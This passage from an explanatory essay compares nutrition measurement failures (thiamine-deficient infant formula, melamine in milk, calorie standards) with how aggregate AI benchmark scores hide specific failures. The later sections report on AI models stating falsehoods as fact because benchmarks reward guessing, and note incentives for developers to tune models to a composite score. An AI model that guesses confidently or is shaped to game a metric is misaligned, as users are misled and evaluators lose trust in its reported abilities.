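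Three infants died during the outbreak, and Shamir reports a fourth death more than six years later. More than 20 children had severe neurological damage. In seven children who had seizures when they fell ill, the seizures stopped but later returned, and doctors could not control them in four of the children. An estimated 3,500 infants had drunk the formula, according to *Acute ophthalmoplegia and nystagmus in infants fed a thiamine-deficient formula* (2005), so most did not become seriously ill. Many were also eating other food. Ornoy, Tekuzener and colleagues followed 216 exposed children who had shown no clear illness and found no severe lasting effects (*Lack of severe long-term outcomes of acute, subclinical B 1 deficiency*, 2013).

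By 2003 chemists had known how to measure thiamine for decades, and the manufacturer had a procedure for it. The procedure failed because people treated a missing result as a satisfactory one. Israel then began testing every shipment of formula, at considerable public expense. Shamir favors leaving the main responsibility with manufacturers and adding occasional independent tests.

### Hunger and inadequate diets today

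WFP's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) estimates that 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, were hungry in 2025, nearly 14 million fewer than in 2024. The estimate's range is 608 to 696 million, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026). Hunger here means that a person's usual diet provides too little energy for a healthy, active life.

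Estimates of vitamin and mineral shortages are far larger. In *Impact of large-scale food fortification programmes on micronutrient inadequacies*, Friesen, Free and colleagues (2026) modelled the intake of 13 micronutrients in 185 countries. Even after allowing for fortified food, they estimated 38.6 billion cases of inadequate intake. Each case is one person getting too little of one nutrient, so the average is about five of the 13 nutrients per person.

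The two estimates differ mainly because one measures energy and the other measures vitamins and minerals. The model also assumes fixed calorie intakes across countries, so its results mostly reflect what people eat rather than whether they eat enough. An inadequate intake is also much less serious than a deficiency disease. About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day prevents scurvy, but the requirements used in such studies are several times higher, so a person can fall short of them for years without getting scurvy.

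The hunger figure comes with a range, but Friesen and colleagues could not calculate one for their estimates because too much of the underlying data was missing. They estimate that adding iodine to salt and other foods has cut the number of people with inadequate iodine from 3.8 billion to 473 million. Yet the 2024 study that supplied their intake data had put the number without fortification at more than 5 billion. Surveys of deficiency itself, which are more direct evidence, suggest that 372 million children under five and 1.2 billion women of childbearing age lack at least one of iron, zinc, folate and vitamin A.

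Global totals can also miss people in rich countries who eat a narrow range of foods. *Scurvy incidence trend among children hospitalised in France, 2015–2023* counts 888 cases and finds a marked rise after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Contemporary Scurvy in Vulnerable Populations in High-Income Countries* finds that many recent patients had autism, psychiatric illness or very selective eating habits. Food was available to them, and many probably got enough calories.

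UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual UN report, added a simple check on diet quality by monitoring how varied the diets of women and young children are. In the latest figures, 37.3 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 and 69.2 per cent of children aged 6 to 23 months did not eat the minimum variety of foods.

### When a separate measure misleads

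Food chemists usually measure nitrogen and multiply it by a fixed factor to estimate protein. For milk the factor is 6.38. The method assumes that nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein, and in 2008 Chinese milk suppliers were exploiting that assumption with melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram registers as

0.666 × 6.38 = about 4.25 grams of protein

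Suppose a litre of milk contains 30 grams of protein and a dealer replaces a tenth of it with water. The protein falls to 27 grams, but adding 0.7 grams of melamine brings the test result back to 30. The dealer can then sell the watered milk at full price.

Melamine caused kidney stones in babies who drank formula made from this milk. China's health ministry counted about 294,000 affected children, nearly 52,000 of whom were hospitalized, and linked six deaths to the formula. Regulators had been warned the year before, when American investigators found melamine in Chinese wheat gluten used for pet food. The ordinary nitrogen test worked well enough until suppliers had a financial reason to cheat it. Chemists can guard against such cheating by using acid to separate the protein from the rest of the milk before measuring nitrogen, or by testing for melamine directly.

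Measurements of beta-carotene misled researchers even though no one committed fraud. Beta-carotene is an orange pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables that the body converts into vitamin A. Many studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate more of it or had more in their blood, so researchers tested whether supplements would protect people at high risk.

The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study randomly assigned 29,133 Finnish men who smoked to take supplements or a placebo. Half took 20 milligrams of beta-carotene a day, and the trial lasted five to eight years. The level of beta-carotene in their blood rose more than tenfold. Among the men who took it, 474 developed lung cancer, compared with 402 of those who did not, an increase of 18 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 36 per cent). That is about one extra case a year for every 1,100 smokers.

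An American trial, CARET, gave beta-carotene with vitamin A or a placebo to 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. Those who took the supplements had 28 per cent more lung cancer (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 57 per cent) and 17 per cent more deaths from all causes than those on the placebo. The organisers stopped the treatment 21 months early. CARET cannot separate the effect of beta-carotene from that of vitamin A, but the Finnish trial had found harm from beta-carotene without added vitamin A. In a third trial, 22,071 American doctors, few of them smokers, took beta-carotene or a placebo for about twelve years, with no clear benefit or harm.

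In the Finnish trial, men who had more beta-carotene in their blood at the start got lung cancer less often, so the earlier observation was sound. But beta-carotene itself was probably not what protected them. People with high levels tend to eat more vegetables and may differ in how much they smoke. No experiments had shown that a lack of beta-carotene causes lung cancer, as they had for thiamine and beriberi, and most of the men in these trials were not known to be deficient in it.

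### What calories still measure well

In a famine, energy is the first shortage to measure, because people who get almost no food can die within weeks and vitamin tablets don't supply energy. The first rations in Nepal lacked thiamine and vitamin C, but they quickly reduced severe thinness. Nutritionists also need calorie figures to set some vitamin targets, such as the recommended niacin intake of 6.6 milligrams per 1,000 calories.

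A more careful calorie count might even have helped prevent the scurvy at Kakuma. The standard of 2,100 calories was an average for households with women, children and old people, while young men need roughly 2,550 to 3,900. Many of the patients lived in groups of only teenage boys and young men. Anyone who compared their needs with their rations could have predicted that they would spend the cash on grain.

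Berry-Koch and colleagues estimate that scurvy, pellagra and beriberi appear after about two to three months on a deficient diet. Relief workers can therefore start with grain, beans and oil, but they need to add a source of the missing vitamins before the third month.

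## When can a single AI score hide a specific failure?

An aggregate score can hide a failure when good results on other tests offset it or when no test measures it. Combining the results with a different formula can reveal a failure that was offset, but not one that was never tested.

### How averaging dilutes a failure

Suppose two AI models take ten tests, each with equal weight and a score from 0 to 100. One model is uneven, with 95 on nine tests and 10 on the tenth. The other is even, with 86 on all ten. The uneven model's average is

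((9 × 95) + 10) ÷ 10 = 86.5

so it outranks the even model, and it would do so with any score above 5 on the tenth test. The more tests there are, the less each failure shows. A fall from 95 to 10 on one test lowers an average of ten tests by 8.5 points, but an average of a hundred by only 0.85.

Other ways of combining the same scores reverse the ranking. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and the minimum is the lowest score.

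| Rule | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 86.5 | 86 |
| Geometric mean | 75.8 | 86 |
| Harmonic mean | 51.4 | 86 |
| Minimum | 10 | 86 |

All four rules belong to one family, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses to score general ability. For n scores, the formula is

combined score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The power mean equals the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p approaches −∞. The lower p is, the less a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another.

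The right way to combine test scores depends on what people will use the model for. If the tests represent ten kinds of job that arrive equally often, and every failure is equally serious, the ordinary average gives the share of jobs the model will do well. The uneven model would then complete 865 of every 1,000 jobs and the even model 860, so the uneven model should rank higher. Someone who knew about its weak spot could get better results by giving the jobs it does badly to another model.

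The geometric mean suits work that needs every skill in turn. If the scores are the chances of success at ten independent steps, the uneven model has a 0.95⁹ × 0.10, or about 6 per cent, chance of finishing the whole job, compared with 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 per cent, for the even model. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product. But a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, even if that test was too hard for any model.

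The minimum makes sense when one serious failure should rule a model out, as it might for software that recommends drug doses. But it doesn't reflect progress on any test except the weakest, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* considers it often impractical for that reason. A faulty test can also decide the result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, plot one question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, that models tended to get wrong more often if they did better on the rest of the exam (a correlation of −0.45). A mistake in the answer key could cause such a pattern. A more practical rule is to set a pass mark for each essential test and compare averages only among the models that pass. A pass mark of 50 would exclude the uneven model.

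### Why extra energy cannot replace a vitamin

Farmers met the same problem with fertiliser. The German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised a rule in the mid-nineteenth century, now known as Liebig's law of the minimum, which Carl Sprengel had stated before him. It holds that a crop's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to the plant's needs. If a field lacks phosphate, adding nitrogen will not help. Applied to three parts of a diet, the rule is

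adequacy = the smallest of (energy eaten ÷ energy needed), (protein eaten ÷ protein needed) and (thiamine eaten ÷ thiamine needed)

If a baby gets all the energy and protein it needs but only a tenth of the thiamine, its ratios of intake to need are 1, 1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.1. Doubling only the energy raises the average to 1.03, which looks more than adequate, but the minimum is still 0.1.

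Extra energy cannot replace thiamine, and if it comes from starch, it worsens a thiamine shortage by raising the body's need for the vitamin. Liebig's law doesn't account for this second effect. The law can also be too strict when one nutrient can substitute for another. Extra protein can partly make up for a lack of niacin, and fat and carbohydrate can largely replace each other as fuel, so Atwater was right to add up their calories to measure a diet's energy.

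An AI model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses on some tasks but not others. A model that makes mistakes in mental arithmetic can write a short program to do the calculation. But programming skill won't help a model that hasn't learned that two drugs are dangerous together and has no way to look that up.

### Uneven results inside a benchmark

Dilution can also happen inside a single exam. In 2024, Didolkar and colleagues broke down a model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by topic. The overall score was 54 per cent, but the topic scores ranged from 27 to 74 per cent (cited in Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*). Anyone who relied on the overall score would have expected twice the accuracy the model had in its weakest topic. Leading models now answer nearly all of MATH correctly, so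 these results don't reflect their current ability.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) looked for the same unevenness in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested 36 models with public weights from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo families. For each model and benchmark, they calculated Harmony, a measure from 0 to 1 that is meant to be high when the model does about equally well across the benchmark's topics.

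They first sort the questions into groups, putting together those for which the model makes similar predictions. Then they calculate the accuracy aᵢ in each group and compare it with the overall accuracy μ:

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) ÷ b)²)

Kᵢ is 1 for a group that matches the overall score and shrinks towards 0 as the gap grows. The bandwidth b sets how large a gap the measure tolerates. Multiplying each Kᵢ by wᵢ, the group's share of the questions, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a set of proportions pᵢ. With k groups, Harmony is their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

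Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log k

It reaches 1 when every group has the same proportion. A few large groups can lower it, as can groups whose accuracy is far from the overall score.

To see whether low Harmony mattered, the researchers removed questions that were too similar to others. The models' accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, but on those with low Harmony it often changed by more than chance would explain. The pattern held whether they removed 10 or 50 per cent of the questions. So on some benchmarks, a model's score depends noticeably on how many near-repeats the designers included.

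Overall accuracy also did not reliably show how even a model's performance was. As two OLMo 2 models trained, their Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while their accuracy changed only slightly. Larger models were less even in the Qwen and Llama families but more even in the Gemma and OLMo families.

The topic tables show a hidden weakness more clearly. Qwen3-8B scored 57.8 per cent on MMLU's college physics test, which has only 102 questions. It got every solid-state physics question right, but only three of the 17 questions (17.6 per cent) in a group labelled "physics phenomena and applications". A model with a true accuracy of 57.8 per cent would do that badly on a given 17 questions less than once in a thousand tries. Chance is a little more plausible than that suggests, because this is the worst of seven groups. But Gemma 3 27B, from another developer, also did worst on these questions,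 so the weakness is probably real.

Other differences in the tables are too small to trust. The researchers point out that Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B in special relativity and electromagnetism despite a lower overall score, but it led by only two questions out of 14 and one out of six. They describe ARC-Easy, their example of an unbalanced benchmark, as dominated by biology, but their topic table puts biology at 24.1 per cent of the questions. The overall ARC-Easy score hides very little about Qwen3-14B, which scored between 79.9 and 87.2 per cent on every topic.

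Harmony can itself hide a large gap. Qwen3-8B has a Harmony of 0.815 in college physics, where its topic scores range from 17.6 to 100 per cent. Its Harmony is lower in college biology, at 0.784, even though its topic scores there are all between 80.4 and 91.9 per cent. This can happen because the formula sets the bandwidth b from the typical spread of the model's own topic scores. For these tables, b is about 21 percentage points in physics and 5 in biology, so a gap of the same size lowers Harmony much less in physics. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, however, Harmony is higher for biology (0.85) than for physics (0.75). Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using Harmony to supplement topic results rather than replace them. They also warn that a benchmark can have high Harmony and still cover too little.

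### Abilities that nobody tests

If a benchmark leaves out an ability, the ability has a weight of zero. With ten tests and an eleventh, untested ability, the average is

score = (0.1 × x₁) + … + (0.1 × x₁₀) + (0 × x₁₁)

The total is the same whether x₁₁ is 95 or 10. The same is true of the geometric mean and the minimum, because they are calculated from the same ten results. Even if the developer published every score, question and answer, readers would learn nothing directly about the eleventh ability.

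This was the main failure of the calorie standards. Atwater and Mori both published the separate figures as well as the totals. But white rice scored highest on both energy and protein in Mori's trial, so no weighting of the two could have ranked it lower.

Nutritionists did encounter dilution, in which a good total hides a specific shortfall, and their tables handled it well. The calorie figure for Southern families who lived on corn meal and pork looked satisfactory, but the protein column showed what they lacked. "Averages hide failures" is a fair lesson from their case, but it is an incomplete summary of the whole history because it suggests that publishing the separate figures would have been enough.

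Bohacek and colleagues examined ten common AI benchmarks that cover factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias. Using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of labelled concepts, they found 314 that the benchmarks' questions barely activated, including legal concepts and concepts about the AI's own instructions. The best-covered concepts included discussions of English Premier League football. A concept is not the same as an ability, and some of the 314 may not matter. The tool can also only detect gaps among the concepts on its own list, so 314 is not a full count of what the benchmarks leave out.

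### The case for a single number

A score can still predict an ability it gives no weight to if models that do well on its tests also tend to have that ability. The best argument for using a single score is that AI abilities have mostly risen together.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one scale. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart, but Epoch AI can use the index to compare models released years apart.

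The analysis uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). A model that did well on one benchmark therefore tended to do well on the rest. Psychologists call this kind of component a general factor.

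The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of office work or computer use over many steps, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37), and negative weight to understanding video (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the joking name "Claudiness". These models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may not follow the pattern.

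Other researchers have found a larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one dimension explains 75 per cent of the variance on ten common benchmarks, but treats this partly as a fault because it means many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90 per cent on five benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3 per cent of the possible scores existed, so they checked smaller blocks of data with no gaps.

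| Source | Data | Variance held by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, with missing scores estimated | About 50 per cent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75 per cent |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90 per cent |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Four complete blocks, from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13 | 78 to 90 per cent |

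In all four blocks, two dimensions together accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this regularity to predict a model's other public scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted the known scores as predictions with no error. In a harder test on 27 models, they predicted each model's scores from five of its results, chosen at random, and the scores of only those models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points. Their predictions also ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 92.1 per cent of the time when the true gap was at least five points.

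A single score is good enough for someone choosing which of two models to try first, and running dozens more tests may waste money. Calories were similarly useful for finding which households were short of food.

Some of these correlations look stronger than they are among current rivals because the data covers a wide range of models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data includes Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, and GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models when they took their snapshot in May 2026. GPT-5.5 will beat the small model at nearly everything, which raises every correlation but doesn't show that two leading models have the same weak spots.

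### Why one model can still have a gap

A correlation describes a group of models, and any one of them can be an exception. Suppose that a general score correlates at 0.9 with results on a particular test, and that those results have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard deviation of the prediction errors is then

15 × √(1 − 0.9²) = about 6.5 points

If the errors follow a bell curve, about one model in 44 will score at least 13 points lower than its general score predicts. If the same held for each of 133 benchmarks, an average model would fall that far short on about three of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a few very large errors, so the real errors are worse than a bell curve implies. They reported medians partly for that reason, but a median error of 4 points doesn't show how large the bigger half of the errors get. They also caution that running a benchmark can still show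 where a model fails.

Correlations also don't reveal a failure that all the models share. Principal component analysis measures only how models differ. If every model scored 10 on some test, that test would contribute nothing to the variance, and the general factor would look as strong as before. The method also can't predict an ability that nobody has tested in any model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included a benchmark only if at least eight models had been tested on it.

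Jiang and colleagues draw on the standards for educational and psychological tests, which call for evidence that the parts of a test belong together before one score is used to summarise them. A strong general factor provides such evidence for the tests in the data, but it does not show that a particular model has no dangerous gap.

### How training for a score could separate abilities

The correlations could weaken if developers train models for the tests that make up a score. Suppose two abilities have each risen by ten points with every new model because both improved with more computing power and more varied data. A developer then trains heavily for the first, which benchmarks measure, and it rises by 30 points while the second rises by five. Anyone relying on the old pattern would expect the second to rise by 30 points too, and would overestimate it by 25. The dealers who added melamine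 to milk similarly broke the link between nitrogen and protein by raising the nitrogen reading without adding protein.

The chance that a single score hides a specific failure depends on why AI abilities have risen together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but an ability that nobody tests or pays for would be far more likely to lag in the contingent one.

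Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other multi-step work, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, though that training may improve other skills too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research suggesting that their own second dimension may partly reflect how much a model was trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

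Krakauer looks for a change over time, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering. Krakauer says that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. A simpler possible explanation for the drop is that the best models were by then close to full marks on some of these tests, so the remaining differences were mostly small and random, which lowers correlations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, which run to May 2026, also show no sign that the general factor is breaking up overall, although their mix of weak and strong models could hide this.

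Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its results follow the general factor. But it is hard for outsiders to tell what counts as unusual for a model, because they do not know what its developer included in the training data.

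## Which capability failures have remained behind high AI scores?

In late 2026, some of the highest-scoring AI models still often guessed when they did not know a fact, and even the best occasionally missed questions that most people find easy. Research from 2025 found that training models to reason made them more likely to answer questions that have no answer. The tests behind the best-known scores did not measure some of these failures and gave little weight to others.

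### Why a guess pays

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons this happens. First, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce some false ones. Second, most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model to score well also trains it to guess.

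Suppose a model is unsure about 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each correctly. By guessing it earns 25 points on average, and by admitting ignorance it earns none. If each wrong answer cost a point, guessing would instead earn

(0.25 × 100) − (0.75 × 100) = −50 points

More generally, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a three-point penalty, more than 75 per cent.

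Accuracy scores don't show how often a model guesses, because wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both score zero. Even a full table of accuracy by topic cannot distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that makes things up. But this omission is easier to fix than the missing thiamine was, because an evaluator who kept the answers can mark them again under a different rule, provided the test let models decline to answer.

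### How often the leading models guess

The research firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall score called the Intelligence Index. One of them, AA-Omniscience, asks 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that another AI model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. From these marks the firm calculates

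hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are false. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a rate of 59 per cent, it would give wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, and with a rate of 4 per cent, it would give wrong answers to 16.

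The figures below come mainly from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Argon's index score follows from Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), which puts it nine points below Carbon's score of 59 in October.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Index score | Hallucination rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
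| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Max | About 62 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 60 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 59 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Max | 57 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | About 50 | 4 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The top setting was "high" for Google's two models and "max" for the others, but different companies' settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Google replaced Argon, which guessed least, in the Gemini app with the newer Gemini 4 Neon, which ranks third on the index.

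The index does include guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the total, and the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer makes up another 5 per cent. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon is therefore worth

5 × (0.59 − 0.04) = 2.75 points

Astra leads by about 12 points despite this. The hallucination rate would have to make up between a fifth and a quarter of the index to cancel that lead. This is dilution, and the problem is visible in the separate results, as it is in the protein column of Atwater's tables.

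Even a 5 per cent weight can change a close ranking. Carbon's lower rate earned it about two points more than Opus 5.5, and it led by only one, so it would probably have ranked below Opus without this component. Whether 5 per cent is enough depends on the use, because a programmer who runs every piece of code before relying on it can tolerate more guessing than a nurse looking up a drug dose.

The index also discourages guessing on this test more than its weights suggest. Suppose a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, gets 750 wrong and declines the rest. The test's two components earn it 7.5 index points. If it then guesses on 100 of the questions it had declined and gets 25 right, its accuracy rises from 50 to 50.8 per cent, but its index points fall to about 7.3. This model would have to guess right more than about two-thirds of the time to raise its index score.

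Another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, still rewards guessing. Its 1,000 difficult questions count for 10 per cent of the total, and a model gets no credit for declining to answer. A developer who wants to raise the total therefore has reason to reduce guessing on the other test and encourage it on this one. To address this kind of scoring, Kalai and colleagues recommended changing how existing benchmarks mark uncertainty instead of adding more hallucination tests.

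The hallucination rate can also mislead if people read it as the chance that an answer is wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 and 26 per cent. Ignoring partial answers, GPT-5 answered about 49 per cent of all the questions wrongly, compared with 22 per cent for Haiku. But when they did give an answer, GPT-5 was wrong 56 per cent of the time and Haiku 58 per cent. Haiku made fewer false statements because it answered less often, and its answers were no more trustworthy. (The test has since changed, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

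AA-Omniscience also has a net score, which adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. This score can hide guessing too, because a model that knows a lot can offset its wrong answers with right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's model came first on the test, but *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports that its hallucination rate was 88 per cent.

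Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led the overall index when it came out, had a guessing rate 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate fell from 92 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

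### Mistakes on easy questions

A benchmark of hard problems cannot show how often a model fails at simple ones. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 text and image questions to measure this. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

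The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured how often each was right on a single try, whether it could succeed at least once in four tries, and whether it was right consistently across repeated tries and variations.

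| Result for the five best models | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96 to 98 |
| At least one success in four tries, by family | 100 |
| Consistently right, by family | 80.5 to 92.4 (average 85.8) |

The perfect score in the second row means these models succeeded at every kind of task in the exam at least once, but they did not succeed every time. Smaller models were far less dependable. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

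For the best models, the drop from about 97 to 86 per cent could occur without a hidden weakness. A model that made random slips on 3 per cent of its answers would get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴), and 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The drop is therefore neither dilution nor omission, since the single-try score includes the slips. That score accurately measures how often the model is right, but it is a poor guide for someone who needs a long run of work without mistakes.

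However, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. That is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate, so it partly depends on how many questions had images. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. The exam's total score makes this weakness harder to see, and the Intelligence Index mostly omits it, because its tests are mainly text and Artificial Analysis reports visual reasoning separately.

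Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were likely to cause mistakes. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models available in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers then checked that the task was simple and relatable and that a failure would look absurd.

This selection makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. Suppose models fail one candidate question once in 1,000 tries and another once in 100. If the failures are independent, the first has a 2 per cent chance of passing the filter and the second an 18 per cent chance, so questions that models fail more often are more likely to end up in the exam. The scores therefore don't measure how often models make silly mistakes in everyday use, and probably overstate it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out months after the selection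 and was still consistent on only 92.4 per cent of the families, so some of these mistakes persist in a new generation of models.

People would not score 100 per cent under the same rule either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a single word in everyday reasoning problems, such as whether a bowl of soup gets warmer or colder. The change caused both people and models to make mistakes, and on similar problems. People who missed a question the first time they saw it were also 3.84 times as likely to miss it the second time (95 per cent confidence interval 2.92 to 5.07).

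Models now score nearly as well as people on some easy tests. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions that need only a high-school education, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9, a difference that means little with so few people. The benchmark's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested.

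### When training for one ability harms another

Extra starch adds energy to a diet but also raises the body's need for thiamine. Reasoning training may have had a similar side effect on AI models. It rewards a model for working through a problem to the right answer. If every training problem has an answer, the model gets no practice at saying that a problem has none.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which a careful person would decline to answer definitively. These questions had no known answer, left out necessary information, rested on a false premise, asked for a subjective judgement or depended on outdated information. Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining by 24 per cent on average, and it did so even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers had trained them to reason. Larger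 models did little better than smaller ones.

Reasoning training raises a model's score on mathematics benchmarks in which every problem has a solution, but the model now also "solves" impossible problems. Because these benchmarks contain no impossible problems, breaking down the score by topic or difficulty cannot reveal this failure.

The models may still be able to recognise such problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this. It also proposes a way to make them abstain more often. If that finding is right, reasoning training mainly changed how the models respond to such problems, which should be easier to correct than a missing ability.

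Newer results suggest that strong reasoning need not lead to more guessing. Argon had a 4 per cent hallucination rate at its highest reasoning setting, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than earlier OpenAI models on hard reasoning tests and guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not overturn Kirichenko and colleagues' finding, because the questions in AA-Omniscience do have answers and a new release differs from its predecessor in many ways besides reasoning training. A direct test would give the same unanswerable questions to a current model before and after that training.

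In some recent cases, one ability also got worse as the total score rose. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the Intelligence Index, but the hallucination rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points over its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, but lost 14 on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. The Intelligence Index does not include that test. The firm's separate coding index does, but the 14-point loss lowered that total by only three points.

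### What the high scores got right

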